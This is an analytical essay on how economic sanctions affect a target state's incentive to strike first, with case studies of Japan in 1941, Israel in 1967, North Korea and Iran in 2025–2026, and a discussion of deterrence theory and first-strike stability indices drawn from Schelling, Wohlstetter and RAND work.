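One reason for B to doubt the promise is that A may want something it hasn't asked for. In April 1991, after the war over Kuwait, the UN Security Council said it would keep its sanctions on Iraq until Iraq disclosed its weapons programmes, recognised the border and paid reparations. Drezner (1999) notes in *The Sanctions Paradox* that the coalition also wanted Saddam Hussein gone, though it didn't demand this. If he believed that the sanctions would last as long as he stayed in power, he had little to gain by complying. Drezner reports that Iraq gave way only when the coalition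 added military threats.

A target may also remain exposed after sanctions are lifted. The United Nations lifted its sanctions on Libya in September 2003, and the United States ended most of its trade embargo in 2004. But when Qaddafi turned his forces on protesters in 2011, the Security Council imposed new sanctions, shortly before the air campaign that helped to overthrow him. The new sanctions had a different cause from the earlier ones, but he no longer had the weapons programmes that might have made outside powers hesitate.

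The United States lifted its nuclear-related sanctions on Iran in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had carried out its first obligations under the nuclear deal. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions by November, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

But Iran could recover more of what it had given up than Libya could. Iran had accepted limits on enriching uranium but kept the knowledge and much of the equipment, so it could expand enrichment again from 2019. Libya had shipped its equipment to the United States. A state that can reverse its concession doesn't need to be 74% sure of relief, because it can accept the deal and reconsider if the sanctions return. The coercer, though, would prefer a concession that the target can't reverse.

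A state also loses more by conceding when it expects further disputes. Suppose B would lose 30 from sanctions and 20 from conceding, so it should concede if this is its only dispute with A. But if B expects four more disputes with A, and thinks that looking weak now will make it lose another 4 in each, its total loss from conceding is 36 and it should hold out.

Drezner built a theory of sanctions on this idea. A state that expects frequent conflict with a rival is quick to impose sanctions, even at considerable cost to itself, because it too worries about who will be stronger in the next dispute. But its rival has the same worry and concedes little. Allies seldom sanction each other, but when they do, the target concedes more, because it has less reason to fear that its ally will exploit the concession. Drezner contrasts Iraq with Israel. Iraq lost about half its annual output to sanctions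 and still refused to leave Kuwait. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over its settlements in the occupied territories. Yitzhak Shamir's government refused to stop building them and lost the 1992 election, and its successor agreed to freeze new ones.

The two cases differ in many other ways, including what the target stood to gain by refusing. Drezner provides better evidence in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), which tests the theory statistically and finds strong support for it. The test concerns concessions rather than attacks, but it is relevant to rivals that can strike by surprise. Such rivals expect more conflict than almost any other pair of states, so they are likely to impose sanctions on each other and unlikely to win concessions large enough to end them. The sanctions then last for years, while the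 target's army declines and its trade does not recover.

Felbermayr and colleagues give a reason to think targets are right to worry about later disputes. In their two-period model, neither government imposes sanctions in the last period, because both would do better to settle. Sanctions occur only in the first period, when one government expects to improve its bargaining position for the second. A target that sees sanctions as preparation for the next dispute will doubt that conceding in the current one will end the sanctions.

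### Speed, reversibility and what the sanctions hit

Sanctions that take effect slowly are easier to offset with concessions. Suppose a payoff next year is worth 95% as much as the same payoff this year, and sanctions will reduce B's chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.15. If the whole drop comes next year, A would have to give B about 1.53 this year to persuade it to wait, but the province yields only 1. If the drop is spread over five years, just over 0.55 in each of those years would be enough. But B would have to trust A to keep paying as B grew weaker, and A would be increasingly tempted to stop. If A offers nothing, a slow decline only gives B more time to choose when to attack.

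Sanctions rarely work instantly, so B usually has time to attack first. It learns of a ban on the first day, but the ban takes effect gradually, as parts wear out and stocks run down. The danger is greatest when a ban is announced early and B's strength falls steeply some months later.

A target wants sanctions that are easy to lift and hard to reimpose, but the coercer wants to be able to reimpose them quickly so that the target keeps its commitments. One compromise is to exchange relief for concessions in small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other stops. This suits concessions that can be divided, such as removing missiles from a base. It works less well when the target has to reveal a secret or destroy its only weapon of a kind. Some sanctions also do permanent damage. If B's engineers have emigrated and its factories have closed, lifting the ban may keep B from weakening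 further without restoring the strength it has lost.

A government can also choose whether to restrict military or civilian goods. An arms embargo changes the balance of power directly and leaves most trade alone, so the target still has that trade to lose by going to war. But an embargo is the surest way to make the target expect military decline. A broad trade ban weakens the army more slowly, but it takes away much of what the target would lose by fighting. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation reports that sanctions work best when they target the military capability of a party to a civil war. That finding may not apply to a state with missiles, because the parties to a civil war can seldom strike the countries that impose the sanctions.

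Sanctions may hurt people other than those the coercer targets. Davis (2019), in *Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution*, shows that a government that can easily move resources between groups will compensate the people whom sanctions target at everyone else's expense. A ban meant to hurt B's generals may then hurt its pensioners instead. By this argument, narrow sanctions suit target states with little capacity to tax and redistribute.

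Whether sanctions on military goods make the target more likely to attack depends on which goods they block, because a state whose missiles are vulnerable is easier to frighten into attacking. If state A's sanctions stop state B from adding new missiles, A has less to fear. But if they also block radar parts, or the vehicles B uses to move and hide its existing missiles, B will get more false alarms and have more reason to act on them.

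## What sanctioned states with surprise-attack forces have done

Models can show when a sanctioned state would gain by attacking, but not how often governments face that situation or how they respond. Evidence on those questions comes from counts of wars and a few cases that historians and journalists have documented well.

### How often states strike first

Reiter counts three preemptive wars since 1816, including only wars that broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. A war doesn't qualify just because the attacker moved first or claimed self-defence. The Correlates of War project, whose list most political scientists used at the time, counted 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, so three is less than 5% of the total.

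Reiter counts three preemptive wars. Germany hurried to strike in 1914 before Russia had finished mobilising, China attacked in 1950 because it expected the American forces approaching its border to cross it, and Israel attacked Egypt in 1967. Reiter excludes Pearl Harbor because Japan did not think the United States was about to attack. The count therefore leaves out preventive wars, the kind that sanctions seem most likely to cause.

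Adding preventive wars makes the figure much larger. Of 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, 19 to 33% were preemptive or preventive, depending on the coding rules. The range is wide because a government's motives are hard to classify, but even the low end is about four times Reiter's share.

### Sanctions and armed disputes

Several political scientists have tested whether sanctions tend to precede militarised disputes, which range from threats and shows of force to war. Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, found that a use of force becomes significantly more likely after one state sanctions another, especially if the sanctioning state is a democracy. They argue that democratic leaders who impose sanctions commit themselves publicly and will look weak if they back down. But voters and firms at home also press these leaders to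 choose sanctions that cost the domestic economy little. The target takes such sanctions as a weak signal and doesn't give way, so the leader turns to force to avoid backing down.

States that did not impose the sanctions may also act against the sanctioned country. In *Sanctioning Violence*, Peterson and Drury (2011) examined pairs of states from 1914 to 2000, treating each direction of a possible attack separately. They found that a state was more likely to start a militarised dispute with a country that third parties had sanctioned, especially when the sanctions came from a large democracy. They argue that sanctions signal that others can attack the target with less fear of objection.

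These findings don't show that sanctions cause the fighting, because governments impose sanctions where trouble is already likely. Suppose 1,000 pairs of states are on quiet terms and 100 are in a serious quarrel. Fighting breaks out in 1% of the quiet pairs and 20% of the quarrelling pairs, with or without sanctions. If governments impose sanctions in 2% of the quiet pairs and half of the quarrelling pairs, fighting will follow in about 15% of the sanctioned pairs and 2% of the others. The rate is more than seven times as high among the sanctioned pairs, even though sanctions have no effect on fighting in this example.

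Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, built this problem into his theory. In his model, a dispute starts with a threat of sanctions, and the sender moves on to sanctions and then to force only if it cares enough about the issue. Sanctions therefore reveal which senders were serious from the start. He found that sanctions in one year made violence between the same two states more likely in the next, but the pattern was robust only after 1990. The weaker pattern during the Cold War would be odd if sanctions caused violence by themselves.

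In statistical models that try to estimate both effects at once, sanctions made conflict more likely and conflict made sanctions more likely between 1945 and 2001. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, though it depends on the models having separated the two effects correctly. An average can also hide opposite effects in different cases. The political scientist Kavakli argues in *Sanctions and Conflict* that sanctions can reduce the use of force but that badly judged ones can start a war.

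Most of this work is about attacks on the sanctioned state rather than attacks by it, but it still matters to a sanctioned government, which has to judge how likely an attack is. In the example above, the government should raise its estimate from about 3%, the average for all pairs, to 15%, even though the sanctions don't cause attacks. That is still well below the 43% at which a state with vulnerable missiles should strike first in the attack game, but a weaker false alarm could now push the estimate past that threshold.

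Four cases show more of what governments feared and what their rivals offered them.

| | Pressure | Decline feared | Means of surprise | Assurance on offer | First to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Asset freeze and oil embargo | Oil stocks and naval strength | Carrier aircraft | Trade, in return for leaving China and Indochina | Japan |
| Israel, 1967 | Blockade of a strait | Cost of mobilisation, Egyptian build-up | Air force | American promise to help reopen the strait | Israel |
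| North Korea | Sanctions since 1950 | Little, once it had nuclear weapons | Missiles and artillery | Several agreements, all of which failed | No general war since 1953 |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Sanctions on oil and banking | Loss of allies and air defences | Ballistic missiles | Talks under way both times | Israel, then Israel and the United States |

### Japan, 1941

Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and the United States wanted Japanese troops to withdraw. On 25 July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of Singapore, the Philippines and the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The next day Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, against the advice of his chief of naval operations. Britain and the Netherlands supported him, and Japan could no longer buy the oil it needed. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) puts the loss at 80% of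 Japan's oil requirements.

A Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC) article puts Japan's oil stockpile at about 54 million barrels, of which the navy had reserved 29 million. Japan was using over 32 million barrels a year, so the stockpile would have lasted about twenty months. *Japan's Decision for War*, by the military historian Morton, reports similar estimates from Japanese officials. Admiral Nagano told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the board that planned the war economy, expected the country to collapse within two years and wanted a final decision "without hesitation".

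Japan's navy was also losing ground because Congress had ordered a huge expansion of the American fleet in 1940. Japanese planners put their fleet at about 70% of American strength in late 1941 and expected that to fall to about 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. This decline would have come without the embargo, but the embargo made waiting worse because each month the Japanese fleet would have less fuel and face a larger enemy.

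To deter Japan, Roosevelt moved the fleet from California to Pearl Harbor and later sent long-range bombers to the Philippines. Record counts both moves as failures of deterrence. Like the ten bombers in Wohlstetter's example, these forces were dangerous if left alone and easy to destroy in a surprise attack, so they gave Japan a reason to strike first.

The Japanese army and navy reasoned this way when they debated strategy. The army favoured taking Malaya first and bypassing the Philippines, which might have delayed American entry into the war. The navy objected that American ships and aircraft in the Philippines would then lie across its supply line. It preferred to advance step by step from the Philippines, but the army thought this would give the Allies time to strengthen their defences further south. In August they agreed to attack Malaya and the Philippines at the same time. The plan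 did not yet include the attack on Pearl Harbor, which Admiral Yamamoto had been working on since January. Record describes the eventual raid as protection for the flank of the main attack in Southeast Asia.

American assurances did little to change Japan's mind. On 24 July Roosevelt offered Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if it would let the country become neutral, but nothing came of this. Once the embargo was in force, Japan could get relief only by leaving China as well as Indochina. Nagano wanted to drop the alliance with Germany and settle with Washington. The army and its supporters replied that this would not necessarily change American policy, so Japan might make the concession and remain under pressure. Prime Minister Konoye asked to meet Roosevelt, but Washington wanted the main issues settled first. That response convinced the army that the United States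 would never accept its terms, and Konoye resigned in October. His successors decided on war on 1 December.

Historians disagree about how far the embargo was to blame. Record thinks that Japanese aggression was the root cause of the war but that the embargo provoked Japan into invading Southeast Asia. In Prologue Magazine, the historian Robert Butow rejects the claim that Roosevelt goaded Japan into attacking. He says archival research doesn't support blaming the freeze and the terms Secretary of State Cordell Hull proposed in November.

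The order of events gives Butow some support. Japanese divisions began training for the tropics in December 1940, and by January Japanese pilots were photographing the Malayan coast. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, a conference held before the emperor decided to advance into Indochina and Thailand even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. This evidence suggests that Japan had the idea of a southern war before the embargo.

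The embargo probably did more than fix the date. The July conference accepted a risk of war without ordering one, and decided to keep negotiating. In August the head of the navy and the prime minister still wanted a settlement. The embargo strengthened their argument that Japan could not sustain a long war, but it did more to strengthen the army's argument for fighting soon. Without the embargo, the advance south might still have led to war, but Japan could have negotiated for longer without using up its oil.

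Monteiro and Debs treat when Japan attacked and why it attacked as separate questions. They doubt that fear of decline fully explains why, since Japan's economy had grown from 15% of the size of America's in 1929 to 23% in 1940. They argue that Japan fought because the United States could always use its economic power to hold back a weaker country's growth. This helps explain why trade on American terms had so little appeal. But the officials who argued for war in 1941 talked about oil and time, which fits the preventive model more closely. Few of them needed to believe that Japan would win a long war. Record finds that they hoped to wear down the American will to fight and thought their chances would only get worse.

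Scholars also disagree about whether Washington intended a total embargo. Some, cited by Monteiro and Debs, blame officials who went further than the president wanted. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and resulted from a policy dating from soon after the First World War. The answer affects how much blame Roosevelt deserves, but Japan was running out of oil either way.

### Israel and Egypt, 1967

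In May 1967 President Nasser of Egypt moved his army into the Sinai, told the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. The closure was a blockade rather than sanctions, but it had a similar economic effect. Most of Israel's oil came from Iran through the straits. Golda Meir, then Israel's foreign minister, had told the United Nations in 1957 that Israel would treat such a closure as grounds for self-defence.

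Israel could not wait for long. It had called up its reservists, who made up much of its workforce, and the economy could not spare them for months. Meanwhile the Egyptian army was digging in, and on 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt.

Each side also had an air force that the other could destroy on the ground. On the morning of 5 June, Israeli aircraft flew in low and destroyed most of Egypt's air force, some 300 planes by the end of the day. That largely decided the six-day war. If Egypt had bombed Israel's few airfields first, Israel's army would have had to fight without air cover. Few other cases come as close to the model in which the first-strike advantage is too large for any settlement to deter both sides.

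In 1957 the United States promised to support free passage through the straits, which helped persuade Israel to withdraw from Sinai after an earlier war. In 1967 President Johnson tried to assemble an international fleet to escort ships through, but hardly any governments would take part. The promise did not work quickly enough to help Israel.

The evidence that Egypt was about to attack Israel is less clear than Reiter's classification suggests. Egyptian commanders had prepared an air strike for 27 May, which Nasser called off after American and Soviet warnings. American intelligence analysts thought the Egyptian deployment was defensive. Menachem Begin, who joined the Israeli cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was going to attack, and that Israel had chosen to attack him. If he was right, the war was closer to preventive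 than preemptive, and Reiter's count of preemptive wars falls to two. But with both air forces so exposed, even a moderate chance of an Egyptian strike gave Israeli commanders a good reason to strike first.

### North Korea

The United States has sanctioned North Korea since 1950, and the United Nations has done so since the country's first nuclear test in 2006. In 2016 and 2017 the Security Council extended the UN sanctions to most of North Korea's exports, including coal and textiles, and limited its oil imports.

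In April 2009 North Korea said it would consider any sanctions over its latest rocket launch a "declaration of war", according to a CNN report quoted by Venteicher. The Security Council tightened its sanctions that June, after a second North Korean nuclear test, and no war followed. North Korea has used force on a smaller scale. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo for the 2010 sinking of a South Korean warship, which killed 46 sailors, and North Korea shelled a South Korean island later that year. But these attacks came years after the first UN sanctions, and a long dispute over the sea border explains them at least as well as the sanctions do.

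The preventive model suggests one reason there has been no larger war. Sanctions have kept North Korea poor, but its nuclear arsenal has grown in spite of them, so waiting has made the country safer. It also still has something to lose, because China accounts for nearly all its legal trade and might stop trading with it after an unprovoked attack.

In 1994 the United States had reason to attack early, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon before North Korea could use its plutonium for weapons. North Korea had no nuclear deterrent then, but it had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many within range of Seoul. Fear of a war that would devastate South Korea was a strong reason not to strike. That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor in return for fuel oil and new power stations.

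That agreement collapsed in 2002, and a later one broke down over inspections. In Hanoi in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted its main economic sanctions, but President Trump wanted more. North Korea has also expressed distrust of assurances. In March 2011, as the bombing of Libya began, its foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament deal had been a trick to make the country easier to invade.

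North Korea passed a law in September 2022 that allows it to use nuclear weapons after an attack with weapons of mass destruction or an attack on its leaders, or if it judges such an attack to be imminent. If an enemy endangers the command of its nuclear forces, the law requires them to strike automatically. The law doesn't mention sanctions, although it has a vague clause about catastrophic crises that threaten the state.

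The law probably strengthens deterrence, since killing Kim would no longer be a safe way to prevent retaliation. But it also makes a false alarm more dangerous. South Korea plans to destroy North Korean missiles before launch if it sees an attack coming, and each side's plan gives the other a reason to act on weak evidence. More than seventy years without a general war show that deterrence can survive heavy sanctions, but for most of those years neither side had forces ready to strike at such short notice.

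### Iran, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Iran waited and Israel struck first, although Iran had most of the features that might be expected to lead a sanctioned state to attack. American sanctions had cut Iran's oil income and its access to foreign banks, leaving it little trade to lose. Its position was also getting worse. In late 2024 Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed many of Iran's air defences, and the Syrian government that Iran had supported for years had fallen. Iran still had a large force of ballistic missiles, which it had fired at Israel twice in 2024, each time in retaliation.

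Israel feared that Iran would become stronger. After the United States left the nuclear agreement, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms enriched to that level. Iran was also negotiating with the United States, and a sixth round of talks was due on 15 June. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, hitting nuclear sites and missile bases and killing senior commanders and scientists.

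The Israeli government called the attack preemptive. But Prime Minister Netanyahu's main reason was that Iran might build a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months, which makes the attack preventive. American intelligence had reported in March that Iran was not building one. In Debs and Monteiro's model, doubt about whether a state is building a weapon matters less when the attacker expects to lose little in a war. The loss of Iran's air defences had given Israel reason to expect much smaller losses, and Israel could not count on this advantage lasting.

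The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. In September the United Nations restored the sanctions it had lifted under the nuclear agreement, after Britain, France and Germany said Iran was violating the agreement.

The second war also interrupted negotiations. Over the winter Iran's currency collapsed and its government violently put down large protests, while the United States sent more forces to the region. American and Iranian envoys met in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said the aim was to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons and to destroy its missiles and navy, and he urged Iranians to take over their government.

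Secretary of State Marco Rubio also gave preemption as a reason. He said Washington knew that Israel was going to attack and that Iran would respond by hitting American forces, so it was better to strike first. By this reasoning, an ally's plan to attack can create the threat that justifies a preemptive strike.

Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states, where its targets included data centres, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in early April. The first talks after the ceasefire, held in Islamabad, ended without agreement, leaving the nuclear programme and the sanctions unsettled.

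Iran's restraint before both attacks counts against the idea that decline and lost trade are enough to make a state strike. Iran could not have disarmed Israel, let alone the United States, and attacking first would have brought both into the war. It was in much the same position as the weaker state in the unequal pair described earlier, which should wait unless it is almost sure of being attacked. Its leaders may also have thought they were safe while talks continued. If so, the next government in their position will be slower to assume that. These wars suggest that negotiating offers little protection, but they don't prove that a state that complies gets attacked anyway, because Iran had not accepted the American terms.

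Israel's part in these wars also resembles the pattern Peterson and Drury found. The United States and Europe imposed the sanctions that damaged Iran most, and Israel attacked first. But Israel had considered bombing Iran's nuclear sites for years and would have needed little encouragement from sanctions.

### Sanctioned states that never attacked

Three of these four cases are known because they ended in war. A survey that starts from wars and looks back for sanctions will tend to find a link, because it leaves out the many sanctioned states that stayed at peace with the countries that sanctioned them. The largest dataset of sanctions lists 1,412 threatened or imposed between 1945 and 2005, but many of these were trade disputes between friendly governments that were not considering war, so the total alone is weak evidence about whether sanctions lead to war.

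Sanctioned states that could attack by surprise are a more useful comparison. The United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the Soviet Union never attacked them. From 1950 to 1971 the United States banned nearly all trade with China, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and did not use the weapons it built. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs while under a UN arms embargo, then dismantled them. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan in 1998 for their nuclear tests. They fought each other in Kashmir the following year, but over territory they had disputed since 1947.

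Russia is a possible exception. It invaded Ukraine in 2022 after eight years of Western sanctions. But Mayer and colleagues found that Ukraine's loss of trade with Russia after 2014 made a full-scale war more likely, and Russia attacked Ukraine rather than the Western countries that had imposed most of the sanctions.

Japan therefore looks unusual, because it expected to lose the use of its fleet within two years and could reach both the forces opposing it and the oil it needed. Western export controls kept advanced machinery from the Soviet Union but never put its forces' fuel supply at risk, because the country had its own oil.

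## What makes mutual restraint stable

First-strike stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even in a crisis. It depends largely on whether each side's forces would survive a surprise attack. Japan's planners in 1941 could hope to destroy the American fleet at anchor and the bombers in the Philippines on their airfields. By the late 1960s, Soviet leaders had no such hope because American submarines carrying nuclear missiles were always at sea. Stability also depends on how long leaders have to decide, what each side can see of the other, and what each expects from continued peace. Governments can create these conditions, but new weapons or careless policies can undo them.

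### What a retaliatory force has to do

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. In peacetime it must operate for years at a cost the country can bear, without serious accidents or false alarms. Once an enemy attacks, it must survive, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or moved.

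Suppose state A has 200 bombers, and each has an 80% chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles. The chance of clearing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about 66 bombers destroy their targets. If state B cuts the chance of surviving its attack, one of the five hurdles, to 20% and changes nothing else, only about 16 do. B can concentrate on whichever hurdle A is worst prepared for and choose the day of the attack. B also knows how many accurate missiles it has, even if A does not, so Wohlstetter rejected the argument that uncertainty deters by itself.

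The multiplication assumes that bombers fail independently, but a broken command system stops all of them at once. If there is a 20% chance that no order gets out, the average is still 66, but A has a 20% chance of not retaliating at all.

Measures that help with one hurdle can make another harder to clear. Moving missiles by truck makes them hard to hit, but Wohlstetter expected European governments to object to nuclear weapons on their roads. Spreading bombers over more bases helps until the enemy builds more missiles, and one more missile costs far less than one more base. Keeping bombers in the air is also expensive. According to figures given to Congress in 1956, American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, about 4% of the time, though many people in the late 1950s believed that a third of the force was always airborne.

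Schelling concluded that a government should count the weapons it would have left after a surprise attack. By that standard, 200 bombers that are safe from attack are worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving.

Schelling judged weapons the same way. A well-hidden missile that can't hit anything smaller than a city gives its owner no reason to fire first, while one that sits in the open, or is useful only for destroying enemy missiles before launch, gives its owner a strong reason to. Most weapons fall in between. Schelling thought missile submarines gave little reason to fire first, and he wanted both superpowers to have them. The United States had to search for ways to detect Soviet submarines, because the Soviet Union would be searching too, but he thought Americans should hope that the search failed.

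### Why more missiles can be safer than fewer

Suppose each missile has a 50% chance of destroying the enemy missile it targets, and a side needs 50 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately. Schelling used the same odds but required 100 survivors.

| Missiles on each side | Left after the rival fires all of its own | Missiles the rival needs to cut the force to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | None |
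| 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 400 |
| 400 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 800 | 400 | 3,200 |

This example assumes that a country needs 50 surviving missiles to deter an attack and that each missile fired has a 50 percent chance of destroying the missile it targets. With 20 missiles a side, neither country has an adequate deterrent even before an attack. With 200 a side, a country that fires its whole force still leaves its rival with 100, twice what the rival needs. To cut the rival's force to 50, an attacker must fire two missiles at each of 200 but four at each of 800, so it needs twice as many missiles as its rival in the first case and four times as many in the second.

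Larger forces also make cheating less rewarding. A few hidden missiles can tip the balance if a treaty allows 100 a side, but a cheat has to hide another 800 if it allows 400. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) makes a related point about general disarmament. When both sides have few weapons, a small lead matters more, so a new arms race might be more violent than the old one.

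The calculation assumes that the attacker fires all its missiles without learning which have hit. An attacker that can see the results needs far fewer, because it can aim each later salvo only at the survivors. Cutting 800 missiles to 50 then takes 800 + 400 + 200 + 100 = 1,500 instead of 3,200. The attacker never needs twice as many missiles as the victim, however large the victim's force. But it has to wait between salvos, and the victim can use that time to launch.

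Putting several warheads on each missile does more damage to stability. Suppose both sides have 200 missiles with ten warheads each. One side can fire 40 missiles and aim two warheads at each of the 200 enemy missiles. On average, 50 enemy missiles survive, the minimum needed for retaliation, and the attacker still has 160. If the attacker fires 60 missiles instead, it can aim three warheads at each target. An average of 25 enemy missiles then survive, and the attacker still has 140.

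The surviving missiles also carry ten warheads each, so perhaps five of them would be enough. But if the attacker fires 120 missiles, it can aim six warheads at each target. About three enemy missiles then survive, with some 30 warheads between them, and the attacker keeps 80 missiles with 800. An attack with single-warhead missiles used up more missiles than it destroyed, but a missile with ten warheads can destroy several.

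The number of weapons alone is a poor guide to stability. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988), Kent, DeValk and Thaler found that merely cutting American and Soviet forces would do little for stability and might reduce it. They found that the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more, and so recommended pairing any cuts with better protection for the remaining forces.

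### Safe forces and exposed allies

Schelling saw a drawback to making both sides' forces safe from attack. If neither superpower could hope to disarm the other, neither could credibly threaten all-out war to protect an ally. But he also thought that limited retaliation would become less dangerous, because nobody would mistake a small strike for the start of an all-out attack that would be suicidal.

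Gavin thinks the two aims conflict more than Schelling admitted. In July 1961 President Kennedy read a paper in which Schelling advised him on how to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union moved against West Berlin. Schelling wanted to use them to raise the risk of general war until Moscow backed down, rather than to win the battle. Paul Nitze, then a senior defence official, later objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans then twelve, until somebody decided it was better to strike first with everything.

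Nitze's objection is hard to answer. A state that relies on nuclear first use to protect an ally gives its rival reason to fear a first strike in every dispute over that ally. Stronger conventional forces would reduce this danger, though they may cost more than nuclear threats.

### Measuring the incentive to strike first

In the late 1980s, two analysts at RAND, Glenn Kent and David Thaler, developed an index of first-strike stability. Their 1989 report, *First-Strike Stability*, defined the condition partly by what each superpower believes about the other's motives. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, gives a later version of this kind of index. Let *S* be the share of its own valuable targets that a side loses in a war, and *D* the share of the enemy's that it destroys. The cost of the war to that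 side is

*C* = [*S* + *L*(1 − *D*)] / (1 + *L*),

where *L* measures how much the side cares about hurting the enemy compared with avoiding harm to itself. If *C*₁ is the cost of striking first and *C*₂ the cost of striking second, the index for the pair is

(*C*₁/*C*₂ for A) × (*C*₁/*C*₂ for B).

An index near 1 means that going first brings no advantage, and an index near 0 means that it brings a very large one.

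In one of Canavan's cases, each side has 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 safe ones. Each safe missile has two warheads, each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a vulnerable missile, and *L* is 0.6. If each vulnerable missile has five warheads, the attacker has 3,000 in all. It does best to aim about 1,200 at the enemy's vulnerable missiles and 1,800 at airfields, ports and similar targets. The victim has about 550 warheads left, nearly all of them on its safe missiles. The attacker destroys 83% of the enemy's targets and loses 42% of its own. Its cost is (0.42 + 0.6 × 0.17)/1.6 = 0.33, and the victim's is (0.83 + 0.6 × 0.58)/1.6 = 0.74. The ratio of the two costs is 0.45, and since the two sides are identical, the index is 0.45², or 0.20.

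With three warheads on each vulnerable missile, the index is about 0.4. With one warhead, the two costs are almost equal and the index is close to 1. The drop from 1 to 0.2 comes entirely from adding warheads to missiles the enemy can destroy.

The index compares striking first with striking second. Canavan adds the option of not fighting. In his model, peace has a cost of *L*/(1 + *L*), or 0.375 here, because each side counts an undamaged enemy as a loss. Once the vulnerable missiles carry more than about 3.5 warheads each, a successful first strike has a lower cost than peace. But neither side can be sure of striking first. With five warheads per missile and an even chance of going first, each side's expected cost of fighting is (0.33 + 0.74)/2, or about 0.54, so both prefer peace. This holds as long as each side's chance of going first is between 12% and 88%.

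These results depend heavily on *L*, which nobody can observe. A state with an *L* of 0 has no cost of peace and would never attack a rival it trusted. Canavan defends adding a side's own losses to the damage it fails to do mainly by arguing that the results are plausible and don't change much with *L*. That may be true of the index, but whether a state in his model prefers war to peace changes a great deal with *L*.

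O'Neill (1987), in *A Measure for Crisis Instability with an Application to Space-Based Antimissile Systems*, proposed an index of crisis instability, his term for the danger of war from mutual fear of attack. He justified the index with axioms from game theory and a list of properties that any such measure should have. This is a stronger justification than showing that it gives plausible results, though any index still needs estimates of what each side would lose.

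Calculations of this kind also leave out leaders' state of mind when they decide whether to strike. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989), a RAND report, models how people make such decisions. Leaders could still strike for bad reasons even when a favorable index suggests they have no sound reason to.

### Warning, time and inspection

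A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. If A waits for B's warheads to land, it can retaliate only with what survives. If it launches on warning, while the warheads are still in the air, it loses few of its missiles to the attack but may be responding to a false alarm.

A's temptation to fire early depends on how many missiles it would have left after an attack. With 200 single-warhead missiles on each side, A can absorb the attack and still have twice as many missiles as it needs. If B's missiles carry ten warheads each, A may have only three missiles left, so its generals will want permission to fire early. Missiles that are more likely to survive an attack therefore give leaders more time to decide, even though the warheads' flight time is the same.

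A state that receives warning can also prepare without firing. It can put more bombers in the air, call every crew to its post and ground civilian flights so that enemy aircraft stand out. But it cannot keep this up for long. An enemy may wait until the fuel runs out and the pilots are tired, and the defender, knowing this, may be tempted to strike before then. Schelling suggested accepting a lower peak of readiness so that it could be sustained longer. He also thought governments should decide in advance what they would ask of the enemy during the few days of high alert, because there would be no time to decide in a crisis.

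Rivals can share some information without giving up any advantage. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews, and officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin to a possible attack. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where their officers would compare warning data, but they never opened it.

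Schelling argued that inspection can either uncover what a guilty government is hiding or help an innocent one prove its innocence. The second may be easier, because the government wants to be seen. A radar network that cannot catch every bomber trying to sneak past may still be able to confirm that bombers have turned back, if their commanders deliberately fly them where it can detect them. But inspectors have to be in place before the crisis. Schelling therefore proposed giving any inspection system more staff and better communications than its ordinary work required. Inspectors sent to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, for example, might also confirm that no attack was under way.

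Too much inspection can make an attack easier, as Kistiakowsky feared in 1958. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds had once grounded a very large part of the American bomber force. An enemy with inspectors at the airfields would know that it had several days to attack, while one that knew only that such things could happen would gain little. Technical progress can also change what a measure does. Schelling warned that a satellite launched to give both sides warning might be used to find targets a year later.

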